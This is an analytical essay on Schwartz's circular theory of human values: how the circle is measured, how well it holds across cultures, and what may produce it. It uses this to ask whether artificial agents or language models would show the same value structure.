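# Whether the circular structure of human values would also appear in artificial agents

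## The value circle and the question it raises about AI

The theory of basic human values, from social psychology, describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities relate to one another. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published its main statement in 1992. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) describe it as the most widely accepted theory of human values. Its central claim is that values form a circle. People who care a great deal about one value also tend to care about its neighbours on the circle, and to care less about the values on the opposite side. Researchers have reported this pattern in samples from dozens of countries.

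Psychologists have mostly treated the circle as a fact about people, but it could also be a fact about agents in general. Any agent with several goals will find that some are compatible and others conflict. If that is enough to produce the circle, an advanced AI system should have one as well. If the circle depends on human bodies, groups or culture, there is little reason to expect it in a machine, except perhaps one that learned from human writing.

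### The ten values

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, define a value as a goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. This breadth separates a value from an attitude or a norm. An attitude to immigration has one object, whereas someone who values security applies that value at work, in family life and when voting. Schwartz (2022) adds that almost any act has implications for more than one value, so the trade-off among them guides behaviour. He also notes that people rarely notice their values until an act serves one and damages another.

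The table lists the ten values in order around the circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. The right-hand column gives the finer division into 19 values, which Schwartz (2021) sets beside the original ten in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*.

| Value | Goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
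| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Achievement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal; face (protecting one's public image), on the border with power |
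| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal; humility, on the border with benevolence |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Two axes summarise the circle. One contrasts independence and novelty, called openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), with order and restraint, called conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other contrasts pursuing one's own interests, called self-enhancement (power and achievement), with concern for the interests of others, called self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement and lies between them.

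The order of the values is based on what happens when a person acts on them. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example of someone who seeks personal success. This is likely to strengthen the person's social position, so achievement and power are compatible. It is also likely to get in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence conflict. Similarly, seeking novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz points out that people can still care about competing values and pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

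Schwartz treated the circle from the start as a continuum, like the circle of colours, which can be divided into ten segments or any other useful number. In 2012 he and his co-authors divided it into 19 values, wrote a new questionnaire and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries. Most of the 19 values come from splitting one of the original ten, but face and humility were new as separate values. In this theory, a value's position on the circle therefore identifies it more than its name does.

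### Structure and priorities

Value structure is the pattern of compatibility and conflict among values, while a person's value priorities are the relative importance they give each value. Two people can agree on which values conflict but disagree completely about which matter most. Schwartz's claim of universality applies mainly to the structure.

In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann used two representative surveys to compare the values of people of different ages. They expected, and largely found, the same circle in every age group. They also hypothesized that older people would lie closer to conservation and self-transcendence, in which case older and younger people would share a value structure but differ in their priorities.

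Value priorities also have a common pattern. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ widely in their priorities, but that the average ranking is similar in most societies, with care for close others near the top and power near the bottom. This ranking is a separate finding from the circle, so a group of agents could reproduce the human ranking without the circle, or have the circle and rank power first. The second case is more worrying for AI, because an agent could have exactly the human value structure without being benevolent.

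### From ratings to a map

The evidence for the circle starts with questionnaires. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and rate how similar that person is to themselves. The revised version has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values, usually rated from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Averaging a respondent's three ratings for a value gives their score for that value.

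Some people rate every value highly, so researchers often centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. For example, someone who rates benevolence 6 and power 4, with an average of 5, gets centred scores of +1 and −1. Someone who rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3, gets the same scores. Centring leaves only the relative importance of each value, which suits a theory about trade-offs.

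In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) examined the effects of centring in six samples, the largest with 54,673 people from 29 European countries. In the raw ratings, between 76 and 100 per cent of the correlations among the ten values were positive, so the opposition between values hardly shows. Centring makes that opposition visible, but it also removes each respondent's average rating, which may be meaningful. In the European sample, people with higher average ratings more often reported a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people are more guided by values in general, and leave open whether researchers should centre at all.

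Centring also creates some negative correlations by arithmetic alone. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others. With ten equally variable values, the average correlation between two of them must be −1/9, or about −0.11. Negative correlations in centred data therefore do not prove that values conflict. The evidence is the pattern of which pairs correlate negatively and which correlate positively.

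The next step is a table of correlations with one entry for each pair of values, which makes 45 entries for ten values and 171 for 19. A circle is hard to see in a table of that size, so multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the table into a map. It places each value as a point on a plane and moves the points until strongly correlated values lie close together and negatively correlated ones lie far apart. A number called stress measures how badly the distances on the map fit the correlations. When Borg and Bardi forced the ten values onto a perfect circle, stress in the European sample was 0.101 with raw ratings and 0.045 with centred ones. Centring makes the map rounder, but the circle also appeared in the raw data.

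A map can look circular even when the goals on it are unrelated. If ten goals were unrelated, centring would leave every pair with a correlation of about −0.11, and MDS would have to place ten points at equal distances from each other. Only three points can be equally far apart on a plane. The program would still produce a map, but it would fit poorly and the order of the goals would be arbitrary. Support for Schwartz's theory therefore comes from the fit together with the predicted order of the values. Analysts often start the program from the theoretical circle, which could bias the result, although Schwartz and colleagues obtained very similar maps from a different starting point.

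Researchers use a Procrustes comparison to measure how closely two maps match. A map's position, orientation and scale carry no information, so the method shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Schwartz and colleagues used it to compare the maps from 6-point and 11-point versions of their questionnaire, and the coordinates correlated at 0.99 on one dimension and 0.98 on the other. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models, which are programs that produce text after training on large amounts of human writing. They fitted the map from each model's answers to a human map and measured the mismatch as the sum of squared differences, which is zero for identical maps.

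### The circle as a cosine

A simple formula shows how individual priorities can add up to a circle. Give each value an angle θ, its position on the circle, and each person a peak direction φ, the point on the circle where that person's priorities are highest. The centred priority of a value is then

a · cos(θ − φ)

where a measures how sharply the person distinguishes between values. The priority is highest at the peak, falls off equally on both sides and is lowest directly opposite.

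The correlation between two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is the average product of their priorities across people, divided by their shared variance. The product of the two cosines equals half of cos(θ₁ − θ₂) plus half of cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2φ). If people's peaks are spread evenly around the circle, the second term averages to zero, which leaves a covariance of a²/2 times cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Each value has a variance of a²/2, so the correlation is cos(θ₁ − θ₂), the cosine of the angle between the two values.

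Four people are enough to check this. They all have a = 2, and their peaks are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The values are in Schwartz's order, but their angles are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Value | Ann (0°) | Ben (90°) | Cara (180°) | Dev (270°) | Correlation with benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (0°) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Conformity (60°) | 1 | 1.73 | −1 | −1.73 | 0.5 |
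| Security (90°) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Achievement (180°) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

No two of the four have the same priorities. Ann puts benevolence first and achievement last, and Cara does the reverse. Yet both fit the same structure, and the correlations in the last column depend on the differences between them.

If all four respondents were copies of Ann, every row would contain one number four times, and there would be no correlations to calculate. With only Ann and Cara, benevolence and conformity would correlate perfectly, security would not vary, and the circle would become a line. The circle appears only when respondents differ along both axes. They need not be spread perfectly evenly, as long as the spread is equally wide in every direction around the group's average. This is why a shared human preference for benevolence over power does not destroy the pattern.

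This requirement is awkward for AI, because one model asked the same questions many times may behave like many copies of Ann. Rozen and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave language models the questionnaire with no further instructions. The answers either barely varied between runs or were inconsistent across items that measure the same value. A missing circle in such data is weak evidence about whether the model's goals conflict.

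The cosine is an idealisation. Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values, but Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances between neighbouring values may be unequal, so two values drawn opposite each other are not always the pair in strongest conflict. Some support for the shape comes from language models rather than people. When Rozen and colleagues told models to answer as a person who holds one particular value, the average scores for the other values fell with distance round the circle, and a sine curve (a cosine shifted sideways) fitted them well. The formula describes how a circle looks in data, but it assumes the angles and so doesn't explain why benevolence should lie opposite achievement.

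### Where the circle might come from

According to the general explanation, the circle arises from conditions that all agents with several goals share. *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (Schwartz and Bilsky, 1987) proposed something close to the starting point of this explanation, namely that the structure of values reflects how far someone can give two of them high priority at once without contradiction, in motivation or in practice. That idea does not mention humans, but it is not enough to produce a circle. Goals split into two opposing groups would form a line, and unrelated goals would have no order. A circle requires goals that blend gradually into one another along two independent axes, and the general explanation needs a reason why an arbitrary agent's goals would do that.

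On the human-specific explanation, the circle arises from human biology, social life or culture. This view can also draw on Schwartz and Bilsky, who derive the values themselves from requirements of human existence. Both explanations can be partly right. Limited time and resources might force trade-offs on any agent, while the particular values and their places on the circle come from human life. A machine without a body or a family could then have its own circle, without hedonism or tradition.

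Language models add a third possibility, which is that a model trained on human writing could reproduce the circle even if its causes are specific to humans. Rozen and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned human value profiles during pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, though they also allow for later training as the source. They note two difficulties with learning the profiles from text. A text may well present both sides of a dilemma, and earlier studies that looked for value words in texts did not necessarily find the relations that the theory predicts. Still, inheritance from text is plausible enough that a circle in a language model's answers is not sufficient to decide between the general and the human-specific explanation.

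The answer affects the choice of a value-learning target, the description of values that designers want an AI system to learn and act on. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers one possible target, a profile of each survey respondent made up of ten numbers, one for the relative strength of each Schwartz value. If every agent with several goals develops the circle, a system that learns such a profile may treat the ten values as people do, with some supporting each other and others conflicting. If the circle is specific to humans, the system can learn from the ten numbers what a person ranks highest but not which values conflict, so the designers have to supply that information.

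## How firmly the circle holds among humans

Both explanations depend on the circle existing. The evidence for it comes from about thirty years of questionnaires, many designed by Schwartz and his collaborators. It supports the broad arrangement of values better than their exact order, and in some large samples one of the two axes is missing. Almost all of this evidence compares people with each other, whereas the general explanation is about conflicts inside a single agent.

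### The main tests

Schwartz's 1992 study tested the theory in 20 countries with the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate abstract items such as "social justice" and "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. By 1995 Schwartz and Sagiv had results from 40 countries. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to map the responses, then looked on the maps for ten separate regions in the predicted order. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) object that this relies too much on the researcher's visual judgment. They also cite earlier claims that the method is biased towards circular maps.

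In a stricter test, Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) specified the circle in advance and measured how far data from 46 samples departed from it. The correlations they specified fall as values get further apart on the circle and rise again past the opposite side. They also compared a circle with equal distances between neighbouring values to one with unequal distances. Steinmetz and colleagues mainly criticise the study for pooling all 46 samples, which hides any country where the circle fails.

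When Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values in 2012, they used both approaches. About two thirds of their 6,059 respondents were students, and all 15 samples were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. They first tested whether people distinguish the 19 values. The comparative fit index, one measure of how well a model fits the data, should reach about 0.90. With all 57 questions, it was 0.87 in the samples that used a 6-point scale. After the researchers dropped nine questions and moved another to a different value, it rose to 0.92, although the samples that used an 11-point scale still fell slightly short of 0.90. They chose these changes by looking at the same data, so some improvement was to be expected. The model also allowed the 19 values to correlate in any pattern, so a good fit is not evidence that the values form a circle.

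The evidence for the circle in that study comes from the maps, where the four groups of values at the ends of the two axes appeared in all 15 samples and the original ten values formed separate regions in 13. The detailed order matched the theory less closely. The theory placed universalism next to self-direction and benevolence next to conformity, as in the table above. In all 15 samples universalism and benevolence had swapped places, except that one part of universalism stayed next to self-direction in three of them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2012), in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40*, found the same reversal among 10,439 people in Poland.

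The largest recent test is by Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. It covers 53,472 people and 32 language versions of the revised questionnaire, and it reports that the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. However, the prediction seems to have changed since 2012. The article lists the values in the order found in the 2012 maps, with benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to humility, so the new data confirm an amended circle. This is still a real test, because a swap that came from chance or from one set of samples should not have reappeared in 49 groups.

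The amendment weakens one argument for the theory. Schwartz derived the original order by reasoning about which values a person can pursue together, and universalism seemed closer to self-direction because both involve intellectual openness. If the data support the opposite order, that reasoning was not precise enough to predict where these two values go.

The perfect order describes the groups taken together. Schwartz and Cieciuch made a combined map in which every group had equal weight, then rotated each group's own map to fit it. A combined map can be orderly even if some groups' own maps are not, because their departures from the order may cancel out.

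### Where the circle breaks down

Steinmetz and colleagues looked for such departures. They collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. Ninety-five came from the European Social Survey, a large biennial survey, and the rest from 87 other studies. The tables differed too much to combine, so the researchers sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations. They then fitted a circle to each cluster without assuming the order of the values, letting the program place each value at the angle that best fit the data.

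The table gives the results, with misfit measured by RMSEA, which is zero for a perfect fit. Steinmetz and colleagues accept values below 0.06.

| Main contents of the cluster | People | Misfit | Main departure from the predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | 0.046 | Tradition and conformity lie further apart |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 86,337 | 0.057 | Self-direction lies between hedonism and stimulation |
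| Latin European and English-speaking countries | 17,077 | 0.000 | Self-direction lies between hedonism and stimulation |
| Nordic students | 11,152 | Not available | Security lies between tradition and conformity |
| European countries, other surveys | 19,399 | 0.094 | Security lies between tradition and benevolence |
| English-speaking and Latin American countries, mostly the Schwartz Value Survey | 4,743 | 0.038 | All ten values lie in one half of the circle |
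| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 74,136 | 0.080 | Two groups of values instead of a circle |
| Culturally mixed | 20,220 | 0.092 | Two groups of values instead of a circle |

Steinmetz and colleagues count the first three clusters, which contain about half of the people, as successes. The last two clusters clearly fail, and they contain more than a third of the people. Swaps such as the one between self-direction and stimulation matter little because these values lie so close together that their order is uncertain.

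In the two clusters where the circle fails, openness to change and self-enhancement group together on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. People in these samples still differ in how far they favour personal goals over social ones, but the second axis has largely disappeared. The result is closer to a line than a circle, the pattern described earlier for goals that split into two opposing groups. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that the line may run from modern to traditional values, and that a society's norms can link values that are separate elsewhere. For example, if a society's customs include concern for all people, tradition and universalism may go together.

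Other Eastern European samples fell in a cluster much closer to the circle, so region alone does not explain this result. Culture, questionnaire, survey method and age all affected the correlations. Together they explained 11 to 50 per cent of the variation between studies in each correlation, with the highest figure for the correlation between tradition and universalism.

Some of the failures probably come from the questionnaires, including how their questions are worded. The European Social Survey uses only 21 questions, two for most values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers who used these questions across countries could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbours. The abstract items in the Schwartz Value Survey worked less well with adolescents and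 people with less education. According to *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, results from that survey didn't support the theory among Black South African students or Ugandan teachers, but results from a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire later did. The theory is also hard to refute, because researchers can blame a missing circle on the questionnaire and write a better one.

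The same problem affects the evidence about age. If values become organised as people grow up, the circle should be less clear among the young. Steinmetz and colleagues expected this, yet the cluster that best matched the theory consisted mostly of student samples. Their student category combined adolescents with university students, so it can't show when the structure first appears. With younger respondents, it is also hard to tell whether their values lack the structure or they misunderstood the questions. Showing that the circle develops in childhood would require a questionnaire that children of each age understand equally well.

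### Who is missing

About two thirds of the tables in Steinmetz and colleagues' analysis came from Europe and Israel. Eight came from sub-Saharan Africa, and seven of those fell into the culturally mixed cluster where the circle failed. The 2022 study covers a wider range of countries, including China, India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Oman and several in Latin America. But its only sub-Saharan samples are from Ghana and South Africa, and their combined 890 people make up less than 2 per cent of the total.

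National labels also make the samples look more diverse than they are. The 400 respondents in Ghana averaged 23 years old, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and the 749 in Vietnam were younger still, which suggests that most of them were students. All the groups answered on paper or online, so the samples almost certainly exclude people who cannot read and people in small societies with little schooling or paid work. Nearly all the samples come from societies with formal schooling, markets and large states, so these data can't be used to test whether one of those helps to produce the circle. This matters for choosing between the general and the human-specific explanation.

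### What centring can and cannot produce

The statistical objection to the circle is that centring the ratings creates the conflict between values. The arithmetic shows that this is partly true.

Suppose that there are k values, that their centred ratings all have variance s², and that the average covariance between two of them is c. Everyone's centred ratings add up to zero, so the variance of the sum is also zero:

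k·s² + k(k − 1)·c = 0

Solving for c gives −s²/(k − 1), and dividing that by the variance gives an average correlation of −1/(k − 1). This is −0.11 for ten values, as above, −0.06 for 19 and −0.5 for three.

A case with three values, A, B and C, shows how this comes about. Four people rate each value either 5 or 2.

| Person | Ratings of A, B, C | Average | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
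| 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 3 | 2, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 2 | 3 | −1, 2, −1 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | −1, −1, 2 |

In the original ratings the values are unrelated. Of the two people who rate A highly, one also rates B highly and the other doesn't. Centring alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between A and B. A researcher who saw only the centred ratings might conclude that A and B conflict.

But the correlations between A and C and between B and C are also −0.5. Centring lowers all three correlations by the same amount, so it gives no reason to place any pair closer together than the others. Ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so if the values were unrelated, the same order would not recur by chance in country after country.

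Centring can distort results more when people's rating habits affect some values more than others. Suppose some people rate everything highly, but this habit raises their ratings of benevolence much more than their ratings of power. Subtracting each person's average leaves benevolence too high and power too low, which makes the two look opposed. A single habit of this kind can create one false axis, but not the two needed for a circle.

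The best reply to the objection is to find the circle without centring. Schwartz and colleagues drew their 2012 maps from uncentred ratings, so centring cannot have produced the order in those 15 samples. Borg and Bardi's raw ratings, described earlier, also showed a circle.

The evidence that opposite values conflict is weaker than the evidence for the order of values around the circle. In the three successful clusters, Steinmetz and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.20 and 0.04 for directly opposite values, so people who cared more about one value cared hardly any less about its opposite. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that rating habits hide some of the conflict by pushing all correlations up, which is also Schwartz's reason for centring. But these correlations are also consistent with opposite values being unrelated. Whether the circle shows conflict, or only different degrees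 of compatibility, depends on whether a person's average rating is noise or part of their values.

Centring may also explain the odd result for Nordic students. In that cluster, 27 of the 45 correlations were negative, opposite values correlated at −1.00, and the program could not carry out a standard calculation on the table of correlations. Centred ratings cause this problem because the rating of any one value can be calculated from the other nine. Steinmetz and colleagues did not record which studies had centred their data, so this is only a likely explanation. If it is right, some of the differences between their clusters reflect how researchers processed the ratings rather than how people's values are organised.

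### The shared ranking

Most societies rank values similarly. In the nine samples from the 2012 refinement that used the 6-point scale, caring for close others had the highest average, at 5.41, followed by being dependable, at 5.10. The two kinds of power came last, at 3.12 and 3.05. These figures show relative priorities, because Schwartz and colleagues centred the ratings before moving them back to the original scale.

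The bottom of this ranking seems to vary less across cultures than the top. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* found that Chinese respondents, unlike people in other cultures, gave the highest priority to the safety and stability of society, while both kinds of power were again among the lowest. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) sorted people in Europe by the value that dominated their answers. Power dominated for at most 1.9 per cent of people in any country, while the share for universalism ranged from 2 per cent in Lithuania to 32 per cent in Finland.

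Comparing countries' average ratings of a value requires a stricter condition than comparing how their values are structured. For averages to be comparable, people who care equally about a value must give it the same rating whichever country they live in. The correlations among values can stay the same even if people in one country rate everything higher. Cieciuch and colleagues tested whether averages were comparable across eight countries. A strict test supported the comparison for only ten of the 19 values, while a test that tolerated small differences supported it for all 19. It is therefore safer to say that people in two countries both value benevolence above power than to say that people in one country value benevolence more than people in the other.

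People who rate power low may still want it, since few like to describe themselves as wanting to control others. Even if the ratings are accurate, conflict between goals does not explain why most people put benevolence above power. This common ranking also makes it harder to tell whether the circle holds within individuals, because a person can appear to fit it merely by having ordinary priorities.

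### Across people and within one person

Schwartz's theory traces the circle to the conflict and compatibility between values that individuals experience in everyday decisions. The maps, however, come from correlations across people, so they show that someone who cares more than others about achievement tends to care less than others about benevolence, but not whether the same person cares less about benevolence on days when achievement matters more.

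Two values can look opposed when we compare people, yet rise and fall together within each person. In a hypothetical example, Ann puts benevolence first and Cara puts achievement first. Ann rates benevolence 4 and achievement 1 on a quiet Monday, then 6 and 3 on a busy Friday, when she has more energy for everything. Cara gives the same numbers with the values swapped. Benevolence and achievement look like perfect opposites when we compare the two women, but both values rise from Monday to Friday for each of them. If a researcher centred each woman's ratings on her average for that day, Ann would score +1.5 for benevolence and −1.5 for achievement on both days, and the change over the week would disappear.

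Two values can compete within each person and still correlate positively across a group. People with a fixed number of free hours may have to choose between work and friends every evening, but those who have more free time may do more of both than others.

Conflicts between values within individuals could plausibly lead to opposition between those values across a population. If pursuing achievement regularly gets in the way of helping others, people may come to favour one or the other over the years, and a survey would then find the two opposed. But parents or communities could also pass values on together, so that a child learns to care about both novelty and independence without ever having experienced a conflict between novelty and tradition. Either process could produce the same map of values. Telling them apart requires measuring the same people repeatedly, in different situations or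 over time, which the large surveys in this section do not do.

One person's ratings at one moment provide a partial test. If the cosine model described earlier is right, that person's priorities should fall steadily with distance from their highest value. Gollan and Witte based a method on this idea in 2014 and concluded that the circle can describe the order of values within individuals. Witte and colleagues later applied the method to 92,415 people in 30 countries, using two rounds of the European Social Survey.

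Each of the ten values defined a type of person, with its own ideal ranking of all ten. For someone who puts stimulation first, hedonism and self-direction should tie for second place, followed by achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, with security, conformity and tradition last. Respondents belonged to the type whose ideal ranking correlated most strongly with their centred ratings, provided that the correlation was at least 0.50.

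About 30 per cent of respondents fitted none of the ten types. The share ranged from 18.7 per cent in Sweden to 53 per cent in Hungary and 54 per cent in Israel. Gollan and Witte had found the same overall figure in two earlier rounds of the survey. People who fitted no type may still have a dominant value. Someone may clearly put universalism first but fail the test by putting power second, because the theory says that power should then come near the bottom. Witte and colleagues suggest that many of the misfits may combine values in this way. Careless answers and the small number of questions per value would also produce misfits.

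The 70 per cent who passed are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the threshold is low. Suppose that a person's ten ratings were random numbers from a normal distribution. A centred profile of ten ratings has nine dimensions, and a cosine curve with any peak and height can match two of them. The chance that the best such curve correlates with the profile at r or more is

(1 − r²)^3.5

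which is about 0.37 for r = 0.50. The ten ideal rankings are close to cosine curves, so roughly a third of people with random values would pass the test. Seventy per cent is well above that, but the 46 per cent in Israel is not far above it. At a threshold of 0.80 only about 3 per cent of random profiles would pass. Witte and colleagues mention that threshold as a stricter alternative, and expect that a high proportion of people would then fit no type.

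The shared ranking makes the result even harder to interpret. A person with typical European priorities, who puts benevolence and universalism near the top and power near the bottom, already resembles one of the ideal rankings. That person would pass even if their values never conflicted in practice. People with unusual priorities would provide better evidence. If those who put power first also put universalism last, the shared ranking can't explain it, but the survey includes very few such people.

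The circle can therefore fairly be called universal in the sense that it tends to appear across the populations researchers have studied, though there are real exceptions and researchers have revised its finer order in light of new evidence. It describes how priorities differ between people, but this doesn't establish that the same circle governs any one person's motives. The general explanation would need that to be true to extend to a single artificial agent.

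## What produces the circle in humans

Schwartz traces the circular arrangement of values to the consequences of people's actions. Other psychologists have asked whether it comes from the meanings of the words in the questionnaires or from how respondents want to present themselves. These explanations rest on very different assumptions about the agent. A map of how people differ doesn't show which explanation is right, and experiments have only partly separated them.

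### Requirements and consequences

Everyone has biological needs and has to coordinate with others, and groups have to survive and keep their members well. Schwartz argues that the ten values are probably universal because each helps people cope with at least one of these three requirements. In his theory, people turn the requirements into named goals so that they can discuss and pursue them together. Benevolence, for example, helps meet the need for coordination, while self-direction helps meet both that need and biological needs.

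The requirements do not determine how many values there are. In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz and Bilsky derived eight groups of values from them, including "maturity" and "restrictive conformity", and tested the scheme on 455 Israelis and 331 Germans. Schwartz later derived ten values from the same requirements. The requirements also do not explain the circle, because sorting values by requirement would produce three overlapping groups.

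The order of values around the circle comes from how acting on one value affects the others. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes two motivations as conflicting if they often lead to opposite behaviour or judgments. For example, when a boss asks an employee to do something objectionable, complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. Someone who cares strongly about both conformity and self-direction will face this dilemma repeatedly and will probably come to care less about one of them. Values can conflict even when the words for them are not antonyms, as with "freedom" and "obedient", which lie on opposite sides of the circle.

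*Social values as arguments* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2014) expresses the same idea in terms of probability. Two values X and Y conflict if pursuing Y makes X less likely, so that P(X | Y) is lower than P(X). They are compatible if pursuing Y makes X more likely. Suppose someone helps a friend on 40 per cent of all evenings, but on only 20 per cent of the evenings when they work late. Work and helping then conflict for this person, however much they care about each. The definition applies to any agent that chooses between actions.

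Limited time alone would not produce a circle. If people divide a fixed number of hours among ten otherwise unrelated goals, every pair has the same slightly negative correlation, as with centring, so the goals have no order. A circle requires some actions to serve two goals at once. Achievement and power, for example, are linked partly because of how human societies reward success.

If Schwartz is right, changing the consequences of pursuing values should change how the values are arranged. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) suggests that family doctors might be an exception to the usual circle. Doctors presumably have to help patients in order to succeed, so achievement and benevolence could be neighbours for them. Studying such a group would be a good test, because the two words mean the same to doctors as to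 everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that people expect the consequences Schwartz describes. Maio, Hahn and colleagues showed 60 British students short arguments that encouraging one value would promote another, such as helpfulness promoting friendship. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students gave the arguments an average rating of 6.48 when the two values were similar, 6.02 when they were unrelated and 5.75 when they were opposed. The last two ratings did not differ reliably. The students expected similar values to support each other, but there was little sign that they expected opposed values to interfere with each other. The experiment measured only beliefs about consequences, and these beliefs could come from language as well as experience.

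### Two further principles

In his 2012 overview of the theory, Schwartz adds two principles that help organise the circle. The first is whose interests a value regulates. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly have a personal focus, while the other five values mainly have a social focus. The second is how a value relates to anxiety. People pursue conformity, tradition, security and power partly to protect themselves against threats and uncertainty. Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express growth, and guide people more when they feel safe. Achievement can do both, since success may calm anxiety or express competence.

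Together, the two principles produce the four ends of the original axes.

| | Growth | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| Personal focus | Openness to change | Self-enhancement |
| Social focus | Self-transcendence | Conservation |

The principles do not add dimensions to the map. They describe the same plane along its diagonals. Let p be how far a person favours personal over social goals, and q how far they favour growth over self-protection. If θ is a value's angle, measured from the personal end of the circle, the person's priority for that value is

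p · cos θ + q · sin θ

This is the earlier cosine model in another form, so it gives the same circle if p and q vary equally and independently across people. If everyone has the same q, the circle becomes a line.

In the two clusters where Steinmetz and colleagues found no circle, the contrast between personal and social focus still appeared, but the contrast between growth and self-protection did not. The two contrasts may therefore have separate causes, with the cause of the second less dependable across societies.

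The formula also shows that any two independent influences on people's priorities will produce a circle, provided that they vary about equally and the values combine them in many different proportions. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the map alone whether the influences are the two that Schwartz names.

Both principles assume more than a conflict between goals. A personal or social focus requires other agents whose interests can differ from one's own. Self-protection requires something to protect and, in Schwartz's version, anxiety. Bardi and colleagues cite a study that compared groups surveyed at different times and found that security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then returned to its earlier level. This fits the idea that threat raises self-protective values. A fuller test would check whether power and tradition rise along with security, and whether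 the growth values fall.

### The meaning of value words

The circle could also come from the way people understand the words for values. *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory* (Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, 2007) describes how this might happen. Someone filling in a questionnaire thinks about how much they care about equality, then gives social justice a similar rating because it means something similar, without consulting their motives again. The circle would then reflect which values have related meanings, and might have little to do with what drives the person's behaviour.

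This account assumes only that respondents share a language in which some value words are closer in meaning than others. It predicts that people will produce the same map if they judge what the words mean and ignore how much they care about the values. Coelho and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil. They used a Procrustes comparison to measure how well each map matched Schwartz's four groups of values, where 1 is a perfect fit.

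| Task | People | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values, in pairs | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten broad values, in pairs | 111 in Britain, 69 in Brazil | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten broad ones | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare the 57 values with the four ends of the axes | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 values along the two axes | 167 in Britain, 86 in Brazil | 0.73 and 0.72 |
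| Sort the 57 values into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange the 57 values freely on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

The fit was better than chance in every study, but some of the tasks gave participants part of the answer. Those who placed values along the axes had first read a summary of Schwartz's theory. Rating 16 values in pairs, sorting them into piles and arranging them on a screen are fairer tests because these tasks did not mention his categories. The pile-sorting task produced a line, with personal values at one end and social values at the other. Coelho and colleagues suggest that some participants made very few piles, which would hide finer distinctions.

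The participants who arranged values on a screen also rated how important each value was to them, so Coelho and colleagues could compare a map of meaning with a map of importance from the same people. The two maps correlated at 0.74, which means they shared about 55 per cent of their variation. This is a clear resemblance but leaves room for other causes. About 59 per cent of the participants produced an arrangement that matched Schwartz's better than chance, and people with more education tended to match it more closely.

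A resemblance between the map of people's value ratings and the map of word meanings does not show which came first. People may rate achievement and power similarly because the words seem similar. Or the words may seem similar because people have often seen ambition lead to power, in which case the consequences of action shaped what the words mean.

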